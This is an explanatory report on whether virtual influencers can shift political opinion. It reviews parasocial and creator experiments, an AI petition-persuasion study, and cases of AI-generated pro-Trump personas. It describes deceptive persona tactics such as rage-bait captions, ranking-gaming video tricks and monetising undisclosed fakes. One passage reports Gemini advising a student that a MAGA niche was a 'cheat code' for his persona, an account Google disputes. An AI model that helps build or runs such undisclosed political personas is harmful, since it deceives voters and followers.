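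The researchers expected people to feel closer to the human influencers than to the virtual ones, and expected the gap to be wider for the cream. They reasoned that pleasure makes people respond to an endorsement emotionally, while someone choosing a supplement may care more about competence and may even find a virtual influencer more objective.

Both predictions came true for the parasocial relationship, but the product made very little difference. The effect size for the widening of the gap, known as f², was 0.002, and researchers usually call 0.02 small. The measure compares what a factor explains with what the whole model leaves unexplained. Here the model explained 78.5 percent of the variation in people's parasocial scores, so the share due to the widening of the gap was:

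0.002 × (1 − 0.785) ≈ 0.0004

That is about 0.04 percent, though an effect this small can be statistically significant with 1,681 participants. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues still advise brands to choose human influencers for pleasurable products and consider virtual ones for useful products.

*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* offers only weak support. Human-likeness correlated more strongly with purchase intention for pleasurable products (0.81) than for useful ones (0.46), but the researchers ran 44 such tests. At the usual threshold, about two would be significant by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for this.

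The human influencers' advantage looks much larger in the Spanish experiment, where people identified with them more strongly by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But the humans were the singers Rosalía, with 27.6 million followers, and Aitana (no relation to the persona Aitana López), with 4 million. The virtual influencers were Miquela, with 2.5 million, and Bermuda, with 224,000. Spaniards could easily feel closer to Rosalía because she is a Spanish pop star, and the researchers acknowledge that fame may have widened the gap.

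The paper's tables also conflict. According to the main analysis, whether the influencer was human or virtual strongly affected identification. In the correlation table, influencer type is almost unrelated to identification (0.016) or the parasocial relationship (0.024), while product type is clearly related to both (0.323 and 0.375). Someone probably swapped two labels. The mistake is more likely in the correlation table, because it is hard to see why a cream would make people identify so much more with whoever promotes it. If the mistake is in the main analysis, people bonded about equally with human and virtual influencers.

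A parasocial relationship one standard deviation stronger was associated with purchase intention 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the other factors in the model held constant. Purchase intention was more strongly associated with believing the brand was credible (0.30) and intending to follow the influencer's advice (0.41). All of these answers came from the same questionnaire, so the figures show only correlations. Average scores on the two questions about buying were 3.2 and 3.0 out of 7, below the midpoint, and most people were not keen to buy either product, whoever was promoting it.

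### From a purchase to a political opinion

Purchase intention after one post is weak evidence of how much a virtual influencer could change a political opinion. Someone who would try a supplement on Miquela's advice might not change their mind about immigration. Buying a supplement commits a person to very little, and few people have friends who would argue with them about it. A political opinion is often tied to a party, a family or a religion, and a new one has to survive months of contrary messages to affect a vote.

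The commercial experiments could also underestimate political influence. They test one post, while a follower may see hundreds over several years, and adopting an opinion, unlike buying a product, doesn't require spending money. Chu and colleagues found that people like virtual influencers less than human ones but are about as willing to act on their recommendations. That may or may not hold in politics, because the experiments were about influencer marketing, where the audience has less reason to ask whose side the speaker is on.

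A safer inference is that virtual influencers give campaigns more control, because this does not depend on how the audience responds. A hired human creator can refuse a line, reword it, publish the offer or later express regret. A virtual influencer will deliver the line as written, and a campaign might accept a slightly less likeable messenger to get that control.

Whoever owns and operates the character controls what it says, and that may not be the campaign. To use Miquela, a campaign would have to agree on the wording with Dapper Labs, which has its own reputation and business to protect. If the campaign commissioned a new persona, it could write every word, but the persona would start with no followers and no one attached to it. Chu and colleagues found virtual influencers less persuasive than humans under those conditions.

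## Whether the attachment can move political opinion

The worry about virtual influencers in politics rests on an argument that people seldom spell out:

- Followers bond with virtual influencers much as they bond with human creators.
- Human creators change the political views of followers who have bonded with them.
- So virtual influencers can change their followers' political views.

The experiments with CodeMiko, Ava and the filtered Dutch influencer support the claim about bonding, at least for bonds up to a month old. Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers with many followers persuade about as well as humans, though their evidence comes from marketing.

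The claim about human creators is harder to test, because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows a progressive creator and holds progressive views may have held those views before following the creator. To test the claim, researchers have to randomly assign people to creators and keep them watching long enough for a bond to form.

### Paying people to follow creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, did this during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and surveyed them in August, in the week before the election and in January. Between August and December, most participants received recommendations to follow five creators who were new to them. An algorithm matched the creators to each person's interests, but chance determined which of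 three pools of 20 creators it drew on:

- Mostly apolitical creators posted about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrity news. They were also fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on climate, democracy, the economy or health. About 20 percent of their videos were political.
- Mostly political creators commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. About 77 percent of their videos were political.
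- Non-political creators served as a placebo. They posted comedy, travel, animals and the like.

Another group received the initiative's messages as five bullet points, by text message and email, every two weeks. A control group received nothing. Managers of the initiative co-wrote the paper, but only the academic authors collected and analysed the data.

A recommendation alone did not make people watch much, and neither did an extra dollar for each creator they followed. Paid quizzes were far more effective. Every two weeks, some participants could earn $20 by correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators' videos. The questions covered non-political details so that the quizzes would not teach politics. People who could take the quizzes watched about 60 videos from their five creators, roughly 6 percent of everything they watched on YouTube. The main results come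 from these quiz groups, which each began with about 360 people. About a quarter of all participants did not complete the January survey.

### What changed

Political knowledge rose most clearly. Just before the election, people in the control group answered an average of 43 percent of three questions about current politics correctly. Followers of mostly political creators scored 19 percentage points higher, and followers of mostly apolitical creators scored 10 points higher.

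Opinions moved less. The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning a more liberal position. A dagger marks the differences that Chmel and colleagues counted as significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Mostly apolitical creators vs control group | Mostly political creators vs control group | Mostly apolitical vs non-political creators | Mostly political vs non-political creators |
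|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy positions, before the election | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15† | 0.12† |
| Donations to liberal causes, January | 0.21† | 0.15† | 0.19† | 0.13† |
| All political positions combined, before the election | 0.04 | 0.08† | 0.11† | 0.15† |
| All political positions combined, January | 0.08 | 0.10† | 0.09 | 0.11† |

On policy, the progressive creators made a clear difference only in comparison with the placebo group, which followed non-political creators, and partly because that group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suspect that the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media in general. The content participants saw there was politically balanced on average, which put it to the right of the liberal-leaning sample. Comparing the progressive creators with the non-political ones removes this side effect and isolates the effect of the progressive creators'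 political content. Comparing them with the control group measures the total effect of following them, including any extra time on social media, and on policy positions that effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The donations are firmer evidence, because real money was at stake. Each participant allocated $100 to up to two of ten organisations, and the researchers paid out 50 randomly chosen allocations. In the control group, 61 percent chose a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of mostly political ones. It was also about 5 points higher in the group that received only text messages and emails, so some of the effect does not require a creator.

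After Chmel and colleagues corrected for 94 comparisons, the gains in knowledge and donations were the most robust. Under the same correction, up to three in ten findings like the shifts in policy and party opinions could be false positives.

The effect on votes is even less certain. Followers of mostly political creators were 6 points more likely than the placebo group to report voting for Kamala Harris, but only about 3 points more likely than the control group. The researchers treat this result with caution, and they found no similar effect in the House and Senate races. None of the creators affected registration, turnout or protest attendance. Turnout was unusually high in 2024, which may have left few people to mobilise.

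Most participants guessed that the study was about creators and political attitudes, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But followers of mostly apolitical creators did not notice their social media becoming more political, and their donations still shifted.

### What 0.1 standard deviations means in people

Chmel and colleagues estimate effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If political views follow a bell curve, a person in the middle who becomes more liberal by 0.1 standard deviations moves past about four of every 100 people, and one who shifts by 0.2 moves past about eight. Similarly, if a question splits people evenly and everyone shifts by 0.1 toward one side, support for that side rises from 50% to about 54%.

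In the January survey, participants rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 32 points. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3 points, which few people would notice in themselves. The average shift also doesn't show whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a lot.

Small shifts are normal in this field, and many campaign methods achieve less. Chmel and colleagues cite an estimate that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican television ads raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points. They also cite a study in which about 140 political ads on Facebook or Instagram had a negligible effect on people's attitudes in 2020.

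Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by 1.5 points, so moving four people in 100 could decide an election, but only if the shift reached most of the electorate and carried over into votes. In this experiment, keeping people watching cost up to $180 per person, and the effect on votes was doubtful.

### Did the bond do the persuading?

The mostly apolitical creators achieved roughly as much as the mostly political ones with far fewer political videos. If participants in each group watched 60 videos, about 12 were political in the apolitical group and about 46 in the political group. Dividing the effects on policy positions by these numbers gives:

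0.15 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.013 per political video

0.12 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.003 per political video

By this rough measure, each political video from a mostly apolitical creator was four or five times as persuasive. The calculation treats every video as adding the same amount, but the first dozen political videos probably add more than the last dozen.

Trust may also explain the difference. On a five-point scale, participants rated the mostly apolitical creators about a quarter of a point more trustworthy than the mostly political ones, but did not feel noticeably more connected to them. In all the quiz groups, people on average felt between "a little" and "somewhat" connected to their creators, and "very" or "extremely" connected to about one in four of them. Followers kept watching several of the creators' videos a week after the quizzes ended, so they had apparently begun to form a bond.

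People who felt more connected to their creators, and trusted them more, also changed their views more. This fits the idea that the bond persuades, but participants rated their connection and trust after months of watching, so they may have come to agree with the creators before they bonded with them. Chmel and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each person's ratings from their answers in August. The results were similar but less precise.

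The experiment randomised which creators people followed, not how attached they became, so it shows that following these creators affected political positions but only suggests that attachment was the reason. The argument about virtual influencers depends on attachment being the reason, because the experiments with CodeMiko and Ava measured attachment.

Chmel and colleagues think their results understate the influence of creators whom people choose for themselves, since people probably form a stronger bond with a creator they chose. But people also tend to choose creators they already agree with. In the experiment, the effects appeared to be smaller among Democrats, whose views were already closer to the creators'.

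Miquela most resembles a mostly apolitical creator. But such creators also risk losing followers when they turn to politics. Chmel and colleagues cite Kim and York (2025), who found that frequent commenters on some Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when those influencers suddenly became political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war. An owner such as Dapper Labs would have to weigh that loss against whatever a campaign paid.

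Trust also may not carry over from one subject to another. In Syracuse University's *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (2025), the researcher T. Makana Chock gives the example of an avatar that sells fashion to tweens but would not be credible as an online banking assistant. Such an avatar may be no more credible on politics, although the human creators in the Chmel experiment moved from food and celebrity news to health policy without losing their followers' trust.

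### Students who did not change their minds

Another experiment with human creators, by contrast, found no change in participants' political attitudes. Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, showed TikTok videos to students at a large American public university. According to Campaigns & Elections' *TikTok Isn't Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests*, the students studied political science at the University of Missouri. One group watched Democratic-leaning videos, another watched Republican-leaning ones, and a control group watched mostly "cute animal videos". The magazine reports that the experiment lasted a week, while Chmel and colleagues say it lasted a month.

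The videos affected the students' moods instead, according to *TikTok doesn't change minds, it changes moods* (2026), a University of Colorado Boulder magazine interview with Landgrave. Landgrave said that political videos on TikTok relied heavily on emotional appeals rather than facts and that the short format left little room for nuance.

The two experiments may not conflict. Chmel and colleagues' participants spent two to three months with creators chosen to suit them before the researchers asked about their views again, and many of the videos were fact-checked explanations of policy. The students had less time, and political science students probably know more about politics and have firmer opinions than most people their age.

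The experiment may also have been too small to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,570 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that size, and few single-campus experiments have that many. Chmel and colleagues managed with far fewer because they had asked people about their politics in August and could compare each person's later answers with the earlier ones. The student experiment is therefore good evidence against large, rapid changes of opinion, but not against small, slow ones.

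### Virtual influencers speaking for a cause

The closest tests with virtual influencers concern climate change and Black Lives Matter. Both show how people judged the speaker, but not whether anyone's opinion changed.

Fanjue Liu and Leping You ran four studies in which participants read news articles featuring an influencer's Instagram posts urging action on climate change. All the influencers were virtual or fictional, but the researchers told some participants that the influencer was human, others that it was AI-powered, and a control group nothing. According to *Look Who's Talking*, a summary of the research from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, participants thought the supposed humans were more self-interested but also more authentic.

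This is a cleaner comparison than the one between CodeMiko and MeghanYeah, because the groups watched the same influencer but believed different things about it. Liu and You expected novelty to make up for some of the AI influencers' lack of authenticity, but it did not. Giving the virtual influencers more or less autonomy made no significant difference either.

The college's summary concludes that authenticity is "what drives action", but the results it describes are ratings of motives and authenticity, which don't show whether readers of the "human" posts did more about the climate. If authenticity affects persuasion the way trust seemed to for the human creators, a virtual influencer would be somewhat less persuasive than a human with the same message.

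A computer-generated character cannot want money or fame, so it makes sense that people rated it as less self-interested. But its owner or backer can want both, and someone who judges only the character's motives overlooks the more important motives of the people behind it.

*Justice behind the virtual mask* (2025) describes an experiment in which a virtual influencer promoted the Black Lives Matter movement. It tested the effects of the character's race and its creator's race. The creator's race played a substantial part in how credible people found the source, while the character's race did not. The effect of each also depended on the other.

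One idea behind the research is the norm of self-interest, the expectation that people campaign for causes in which they have a personal stake. A drawn character has no stake in how the police treat Black people, but its creator may. On this reading, participants considered the creator's stake rather than the character's identity. Operators should then find it hard to make a cause more credible by matching a character's ethnicity to it, as long as the audience knows who made the character.

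Followers of a real account often do not know who created the character. Mia Zelu's followers have only her face and life story to go on, so an experiment that tells participants about the creator cannot show how credible those followers would find her. In the experiment, people's judgments of the character also depended on how much social agency they saw in it, or roughly how far it seemed to act as a person among other people.

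### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Much larger effects come from experiments in which an AI system talks to one person at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person answered some initial questions and was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The treatment group then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign, while a control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

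The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they said they were willing to, then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also became more likely to give money to the organisation.

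Support for the petitions, measured as an attitude, rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information worked well for changing attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, although with eight strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

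The effects on attitudes occurred mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing mainly among people who did. A virtual influencer's followers probably include many sympathetic people, so the character might achieve more by asking them to act on views they already hold than by trying to change those views. In the US experiment, however, human creators shifted political positions but had no effect on participation. This may be because voting or joining a protest takes more effort than signing a petition, and because a general appeal in a video is easier to ignore than a direct request.

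A conversation differs from a feed in several ways that make the petition results a poor guide to virtual influencers:

- A chatbot can answer each person's particular objection, which a post cannot.
- Participants were paid to pay attention, while someone looking at a feed can scroll past.
- The chance to sign came immediately after the conversation. A campaign usually needs people to remember its message for weeks.
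- The AI was a stranger. Nobody had followed it for months, so its success says nothing about attachment.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that research on AI persuasion usually measures attitude change in people who have no choice about seeing the message, and leaves aside whether they consider such outreach legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be reaching them, not finding the right words. A popular virtual influencer already has people's attention. If it could also hold private conversations with its followers, it would combine an audience with a chatbot's ability to adapt, but neither the creator experiment nor the petition experiments tested that combination.

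### What the argument borrows

Researchers have tested whether people bond with virtual influencers, though seldom over long periods. The evidence that human creators change political views comes largely from one large field experiment, in which the effects were small and the evidence that attachment caused them was indirect.

The conclusion applies that result about humans to virtual influencers. It assumes that the bond causes the persuasion, and that a bond with a virtual influencer persuades as well as a bond with a human. The text messages give some reason to doubt the first assumption, because they increased donations without any bond. The second is also open to some doubt, because people in the climate studies found the supposed AI influencers less authentic.

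If plain bullet points can change some people's political opinions, a virtual influencer delivering the same points to a large following could probably change some too. But we still lack evidence that attachment to the character makes the message more persuasive.

An experiment could settle this by following Chmel and colleagues' design with virtual influencers. Researchers would write one set of scripts and use it for everyone who received political content. They would randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

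- a human creator who delivers the scripts among ordinary posts about daily life;
- an openly virtual influencer with the same scripts and the same ordinary posts;
- the same virtual influencer with the political scripts but no personal story, so that less of a bond forms;
- the same virtual influencer with only the ordinary posts;
- the scripts as plain text, with no character.

Comparing the virtual influencer with and without political scripts would show whether it changes opinions. Comparing it with a human influencer would show how much of the human's effect it can reproduce. Removing the personal story would show whether attachment matters, which Chmel and colleagues could only infer from people's ratings. The political posts should begin after a month or two, once participants have had time to become attached.

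Such an experiment is easier to run with virtual influencers than with people. Chmel and colleagues explain that it is hard to find many human creators who will change their content in the same way at an affordable price. Researchers who own the characters can change the scripts themselves, but they would still have to persuade participants to follow an unknown character.

The number of participants is the main cost. If answers from an initial survey explained half the variation in people's later views, researchers would need about 800 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the virtual influencer were half as persuasive as the human, the difference between them would be 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 3,100 people per group. At up to $180 each in quiz payments, two groups of that size could cost more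 than $1 million.

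## Political personas in use, from Miquela to the 2026 midterms

Nobody has run that experiment, but operators have been giving virtual influencers political opinions since at least 2018. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, examples ranged from Miquela, who had urged people to vote, to hundreds of AI-generated Trump supporters on TikTok. Journalists and researchers have learned a fair amount about what these personas said, how they drew an audience and how they made money, but nobody measured whether followers changed their minds. The cases are therefore better evidence of what operators do than of how voters respond.

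### Miquela's causes

Miquela's Instagram profile displayed "Black Lives Matter" for months. Brud's staff also had the character support the Women's March and defend DACA, the programme that shields people from deportation if they came to the United States as children. Miquela's political posts were most often about voting and the separation of migrant families at the border, according to The Nation's 2019 criticism of the studio.

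The posts often advertised something too. In one, Miquela wore a white Prada hat above a caption that included "Hoping You'll Vote If You Haven't Already". In another, the character thanked a fashion label for a T-shirt promoting RAICES Texas, a nonprofit that works for immigrants' rights. Brud also announced that Miquela had spent merchandise income on two washer-dryer sets for a women's shelter, and included a picture of the character sitting on one.

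The Nation objects that Brud chose causes to suit advertisers. A real activist would probably refuse to advertise Prada, but a studio can write a character who supports a cause just firmly enough to appeal to young, left-leaning customers. As evidence, the magazine points out that Miquela's favourite subjects were not very divisive. Republicans such as John McCain and Laura Bush had also condemned family separation, and few people object to voting. Miquela's posts left out income inequality, an awkward subject for a character in designer clothes.

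This pattern also fits McFedries's stated wish to make followers more tolerant. A studio with sincere and fairly moderate views would have written similar posts. The staged 2018 feud is harder to explain that way, because Brud also wrote Miquela's rival, Bermuda, a blonde Trump supporter and "robot supremacist". During the feud, Miquela passed a million followers and Bermuda gained tens of thousands. When the two made up, Brud announced that Bermuda had changed her mind about humanity, but did not mention Trump. By the summer of 2019, Bermuda's account was posting for Pride month.

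People watching the two Instagram accounts quarrel could not tell from the posts that Brud wrote both sides, whereas readers of a novel know that one author wrote both the villain and the hero. Brud gained followers whichever character they preferred, and the audience helped it raise an estimated $30 million from investors. It is unknown whether anyone paid for the voting appeals, or whether they led any follower to vote.

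Other operators also took up causes. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, the trade site Virtual Humans (2020) reported that 35 percent of active virtual influencers had supported the protesters in some way. The site counted even brief posts as support, and several of those it collected consisted of a slogan and the hashtag #blackouttuesday.

Miquela's account is still active under Dapper Labs. In 2024 it showed the character wearing a necklace that read "Your vote matters", which is pictured in Durante's article.

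### Emily Hart and the "cheat code"

Brud listed 30 employees in 2019, but by 2026 a student could run a political persona in less than an hour a day. A 22-year-old medical student in northern India, who goes by the pseudonym "Sam", started posting as Emily Hart that January. Hart was presented as a blonde nurse from Buffalo who loved beer, rifles, ice fishing and Donald Trump. Her reported age ranges from 20 to 24. Sam told his story to WIRED and then to KQED's podcast *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. Much of his account rests on his word.

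He wanted money, partly for a possible move to the United States. He said a student job in India paid about a dollar an hour. He had tried selling study notes and making AI videos based on the game Roblox before he noticed an AI-generated blonde soldier who posed with Trump and had a huge audience. Sam did not name the character, but the description fits Jessica Foster, whose account would then have been only weeks old.

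His first persona was an Indian woman, but Google's image generator made her look fake, and he decided that Indian men would not spend money as Americans did. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) summarises a transcript he gave WIRED, in which Google's chatbot Gemini recommended a "MAGA/conservative niche" (MAGA is short for Make America Great Again, Trump's slogan, and also refers to the movement around him). Gemini called this niche a "cheat code", saying that older conservative American men often had more money to spend and were more loyal.

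Google disputes this interpretation. Its spokesperson told The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* that Sam had asked Gemini how to reach people with specific political beliefs, and that it had "responded accordingly". If so, Sam had already decided to choose an audience by its politics. The audience may also have been partly self-selected, since Sam told KQED that his first four or five private messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies.

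Every day he wrote a caption on abortion, immigration, guns or religion. One read, "Christ is king, abortion is murder, and all illegals must be deported". He believed none of it. He called the method "rage bait", because angry comments from liberals and friendly comments from conservatives both helped spread a post.

Other tricks had nothing to do with politics. Sam would insert a swimsuit picture into a four-to-six-second video so briefly that viewers had to replay the clip to see it. He believed that Instagram's ranking system treated the replays as a sign of quality. By his account, these clips got 10,000 to 50,000 views when his others got 200 or 300. The red MAGA cap also hid the hair, which the image generator often got wrong, and sunglasses hid the eyes. Hart took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers and about one more week to reach 15,000.

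Sam made money from T-shirts mocking Democrats and from Fanvue, a subscription site that permits AI-generated models. There he sold explicit pictures made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and subscribers tipped $10 or $20 to get a reply. He said he earned a few thousand dollars a month. One sceptic on X doubted this, pointing to an account with 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. But Instagram had already removed the main account, so the sceptic may have been looking at another profile.

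Instagram banned Hart in February for "fraudulent" activity. A Facebook page came down later, and Sam says he has stopped running such accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* (2026).

### Why the liberal version failed

Sam also created a liberal persona, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posed with coffee in Brooklyn. Hardly anyone engaged with the account, and some who did called it AI slop. He concluded that liberals could spot AI and that Trump supporters were "super dumb".

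One failed account is weak evidence for that. Ej Dickson, who wrote the WIRED story, thought the liberal character was less developed than Hart. She also argued that the MAGA movement has a stronger visual style online, which would make its supporters easier to imitate in a picture. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave WIRED another explanation that does not depend on anyone's intelligence. American women aged 18 to 29 lean heavily liberal, so a young woman who praises Trump is rare, while a liberal one has to compete with many real women.

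Hart's paying fans were also less deceived than Sam's other remarks suggest. He says he told Fanvue subscribers that the character was artificial, and that most did not care. Two or three had already guessed, and wrote that "you are supporting the Republicans, so we will support you". Hart's politics attracted them because they already agreed, so they did not need persuading.

Some subscribers wrote about their loneliness, their bad marriages or a death in the family. These messages suggest a stronger attachment than anyone reported in the short experiments with CodeMiko and Ava. But they were private, and a person or Fanvue's automated reply tool would answer them, so they are weak evidence of what posts alone can do. On Instagram, Sam ignored most of the 100 to 300 messages that arrived each day.

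### A soldier the Army could not find

Jessica Foster, an AI-generated blonde US Army soldier, had far more followers than Hart, and nobody outside the operation knows who ran the account. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, which reprints a Washington Post investigation, describes more than 50 photos and videos that placed Foster in the middle of world events. They showed her on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran, meeting Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, and holding the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

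Unlike Hart's, the captions made little political argument, and one read only "Best job in the world". The message was in the pictures. *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of* (Diaz, 2026) quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who saw the pictures as propaganda for Trump and the military that also objectified women in the armed forces.

Sources disagree about when the account began. The Post dates the first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, while Diaz says the profile went live on 14 December. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) uses the earlier date because its rules give priority to the first harm. If Foster had a million followers by 11 March 2026, when Diaz's article appeared, the account gained an average of about 9,600 followers a day from the earlier date, or 11,500 from the later one.

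Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, attributes the growth to Foster's apparent closeness to power and big events. Many beautiful women, real and artificial, appear online, but few seem to have met Zelensky. News coverage also helped. Spanish sports media covered a fake picture of Foster at the White House with Trump and the footballer Lionel Messi, and newspapers and television followed.

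The pictures contained obvious mistakes. Foster wore the insignia of a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate and a one-star general at the same time. One uniform had "Jessica" where the surname belongs, and a speech took place at the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The Army found no record of such a soldier. Veterans and users of conservative forums were among those who spotted the fake.

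The posts still drew more than 100,000 comments. Many commenters sent hearts, and one asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?" It is unclear how many of them believed Foster was real, since people also send hearts to characters they know are invented.

The profile first linked to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with pornography creators. OnlyFans removed the account because it requires creators to be verified human adults, and the operator moved to Fanvue. Diaz reports that the account mainly sold pictures of feet, and that tips on a single post could exceed $100. Nobody has published the account's total earnings. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that selling such pictures might not be "Jessica Foster's final form", since an anonymous operator with a large audience could switch to spreading propaganda.

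When the Post asked for comment, a new picture of Foster, an AI-generated "MAGA soldier", appeared, showing her aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Soon afterwards Meta confirmed that it had removed the Instagram account for breaking its rules, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*.

On 1 November 2026, two days before the midterms, an X account in the name of "Anna Blackwell" posted an image of a woman in Army uniform with Trump. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the account seemed to be reusing pictures from Foster's Instagram. X listed the account as based in Nigeria, created in July 2026 and renamed seven times.

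This does not show that Foster's operator was back, because the pictures had been public and anyone could have saved them. An anonymous operator would also have trouble stopping copies, since asserting any rights to the character would mean revealing their name.

### Three hundred accounts and a few faces

The New York Times found pro-Trump avatars that seemed closer to mass-produced than Hart and Foster, who each had one name and one life story. From January 2026, its reporters tracked AI-generated, pro-Trump posts on TikTok and found at least 304 accounts sharing them. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. The Star also published the article, by Tiffany Hsu, as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*.

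Many accounts were plainly connected. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend". The same woman in a wheelchair and the same Black woman in a MAGA hat appeared on several accounts. Most profiles claimed to be from US states, but their captions contained errors such as "presidont". None of the accounts the Times reviewed told viewers that the people were AI-generated.

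Several accounts passed 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated the numbers. The most prominent avatar, a platinum blonde with more than 51,000 followers, spoke with a heavy foreign accent in two videos on 15 January and an American one the next day. Trump reposted a video in which it made unfounded corruption claims against Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

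Another account began in early February with an avatar of a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Over the next 37 videos, the avatar's appearance changed six times, and its hair became blond and its eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs the Purdue laboratory, suggested that some operators made such changes to target particular audiences. They may also have been testing which face drew the most views. Each face lasted about five videos on average, so followers had little time to get attached to it.

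A network like this probably works differently from Miquela, whose writers have spent a decade building one character. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, thinks the accounts create "an illusion of a consensus". A viewer who meets 20 friendly strangers with the same opinion may come to think it is widespread without feeling close to any of them. The experiments on parasocial relationships are then a poor guide to the effect, because they tested one character at a time.

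TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations", which are organised attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. It concluded that spammers were trying to attract engagement, and began removing the accounts. The shared scripts and faces could come from an influence operation, but also from a spammer who copies whatever works. TikTok's finding is some evidence for spam, because the company can examine log-in records that outsiders cannot see. But spam would embarrass TikTok much less than a propaganda campaign in an election year, and nobody outside the company can check its finding.

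Other reporting supports the spam explanation. *Fervent and fake* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes a pro-Trump persona on Instagram whose profile led to a shop selling MAGA artwork for up to $500. Daniel Schiff, the Purdue laboratory's other co-director, told AFP that many such accounts were "using politics as a means rather than an end". The Republican National Committee told the Times that it was not involved. The operators remain unidentified, and different clusters may have had different operators.

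### What the network may have cost

Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of the AI advertising start-up Doublespeed, estimated that each video cost $1 to $3 to generate. If all 304 accounts posted 37 videos, like the one whose face kept changing, the total is:

304 × 37 = 11,248 videos

At Lakhani's prices, these would cost between $11,248 and $33,744. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the tracked account was typical. Some accounts may have posted a handful of videos and others hundreds, so the table shows how the total changes with the average number of videos per account.

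| Average videos per account | Total videos | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,040 | $3,040 | $9,120 |
| 37 | 11,248 | $11,248 | $33,744 |
| 100 | 30,400 | $30,400 | $91,200 |

Lakhani's company sells synthetic influencers in bulk, so it has reason to make them sound cheap. His estimate also leaves out the work of writing scripts and running accounts. But even twice the middle estimate would be less than the $74,000 Kapwing estimated for a single post by Miquela.

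At 37 videos, each account cost $37 to $111. Selling one $500 artwork would cover the videos of at least four accounts, before the cost of the artwork itself. An operator could therefore hope to make a profit without a political backer, but a backer could also easily afford the whole network, so the low cost does not show who paid. Lakhani said Doublespeed had turned down Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, and that other companies were accepting such contracts.

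Making videos is much cheaper than getting people to watch them. Chmel and colleagues paid people up to $180 each in their quizzes, and at that rate $33,744 would keep about 190 people watching.

### Left-leaning personas

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a comparable left-leaning network of unlabelled personas pretending to be ordinary voters. Left-leaning political personas do exist, and Miquela has a larger following than any of the pro-Trump ones. But the operators who supported the 2020 protests were mostly promoting characters that people knew to be artificial.

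Anti-Trump accounts used AI too. AFP mentions a Facebook page that showed the president riding a tricycle down a street full of rubbish. This mocks a real politician rather than inventing a supporter for followers to grow fond of.

Earlier fakes used real people's photographs. According to The Washington Post, someone used a Trump supporter's pictures for a left-wing "rage bait" account in 2023, and others presented European influencers as devoted MAGA supporters in 2024. Operators were willing to pose as either side before they could generate a face. Sam also tried both sides and kept the one that made money.

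### Iran, Moldova and Japan

The closest foreign parallel to Foster comes from Iran. During the fighting in 2026, hundreds of AI-generated videos showed female Iranian soldiers and pilots cheering on the country's military, according to a BBC report that the Post cites. Iran bans women from combat roles, so the women could not have been the combat troops they appeared to be.

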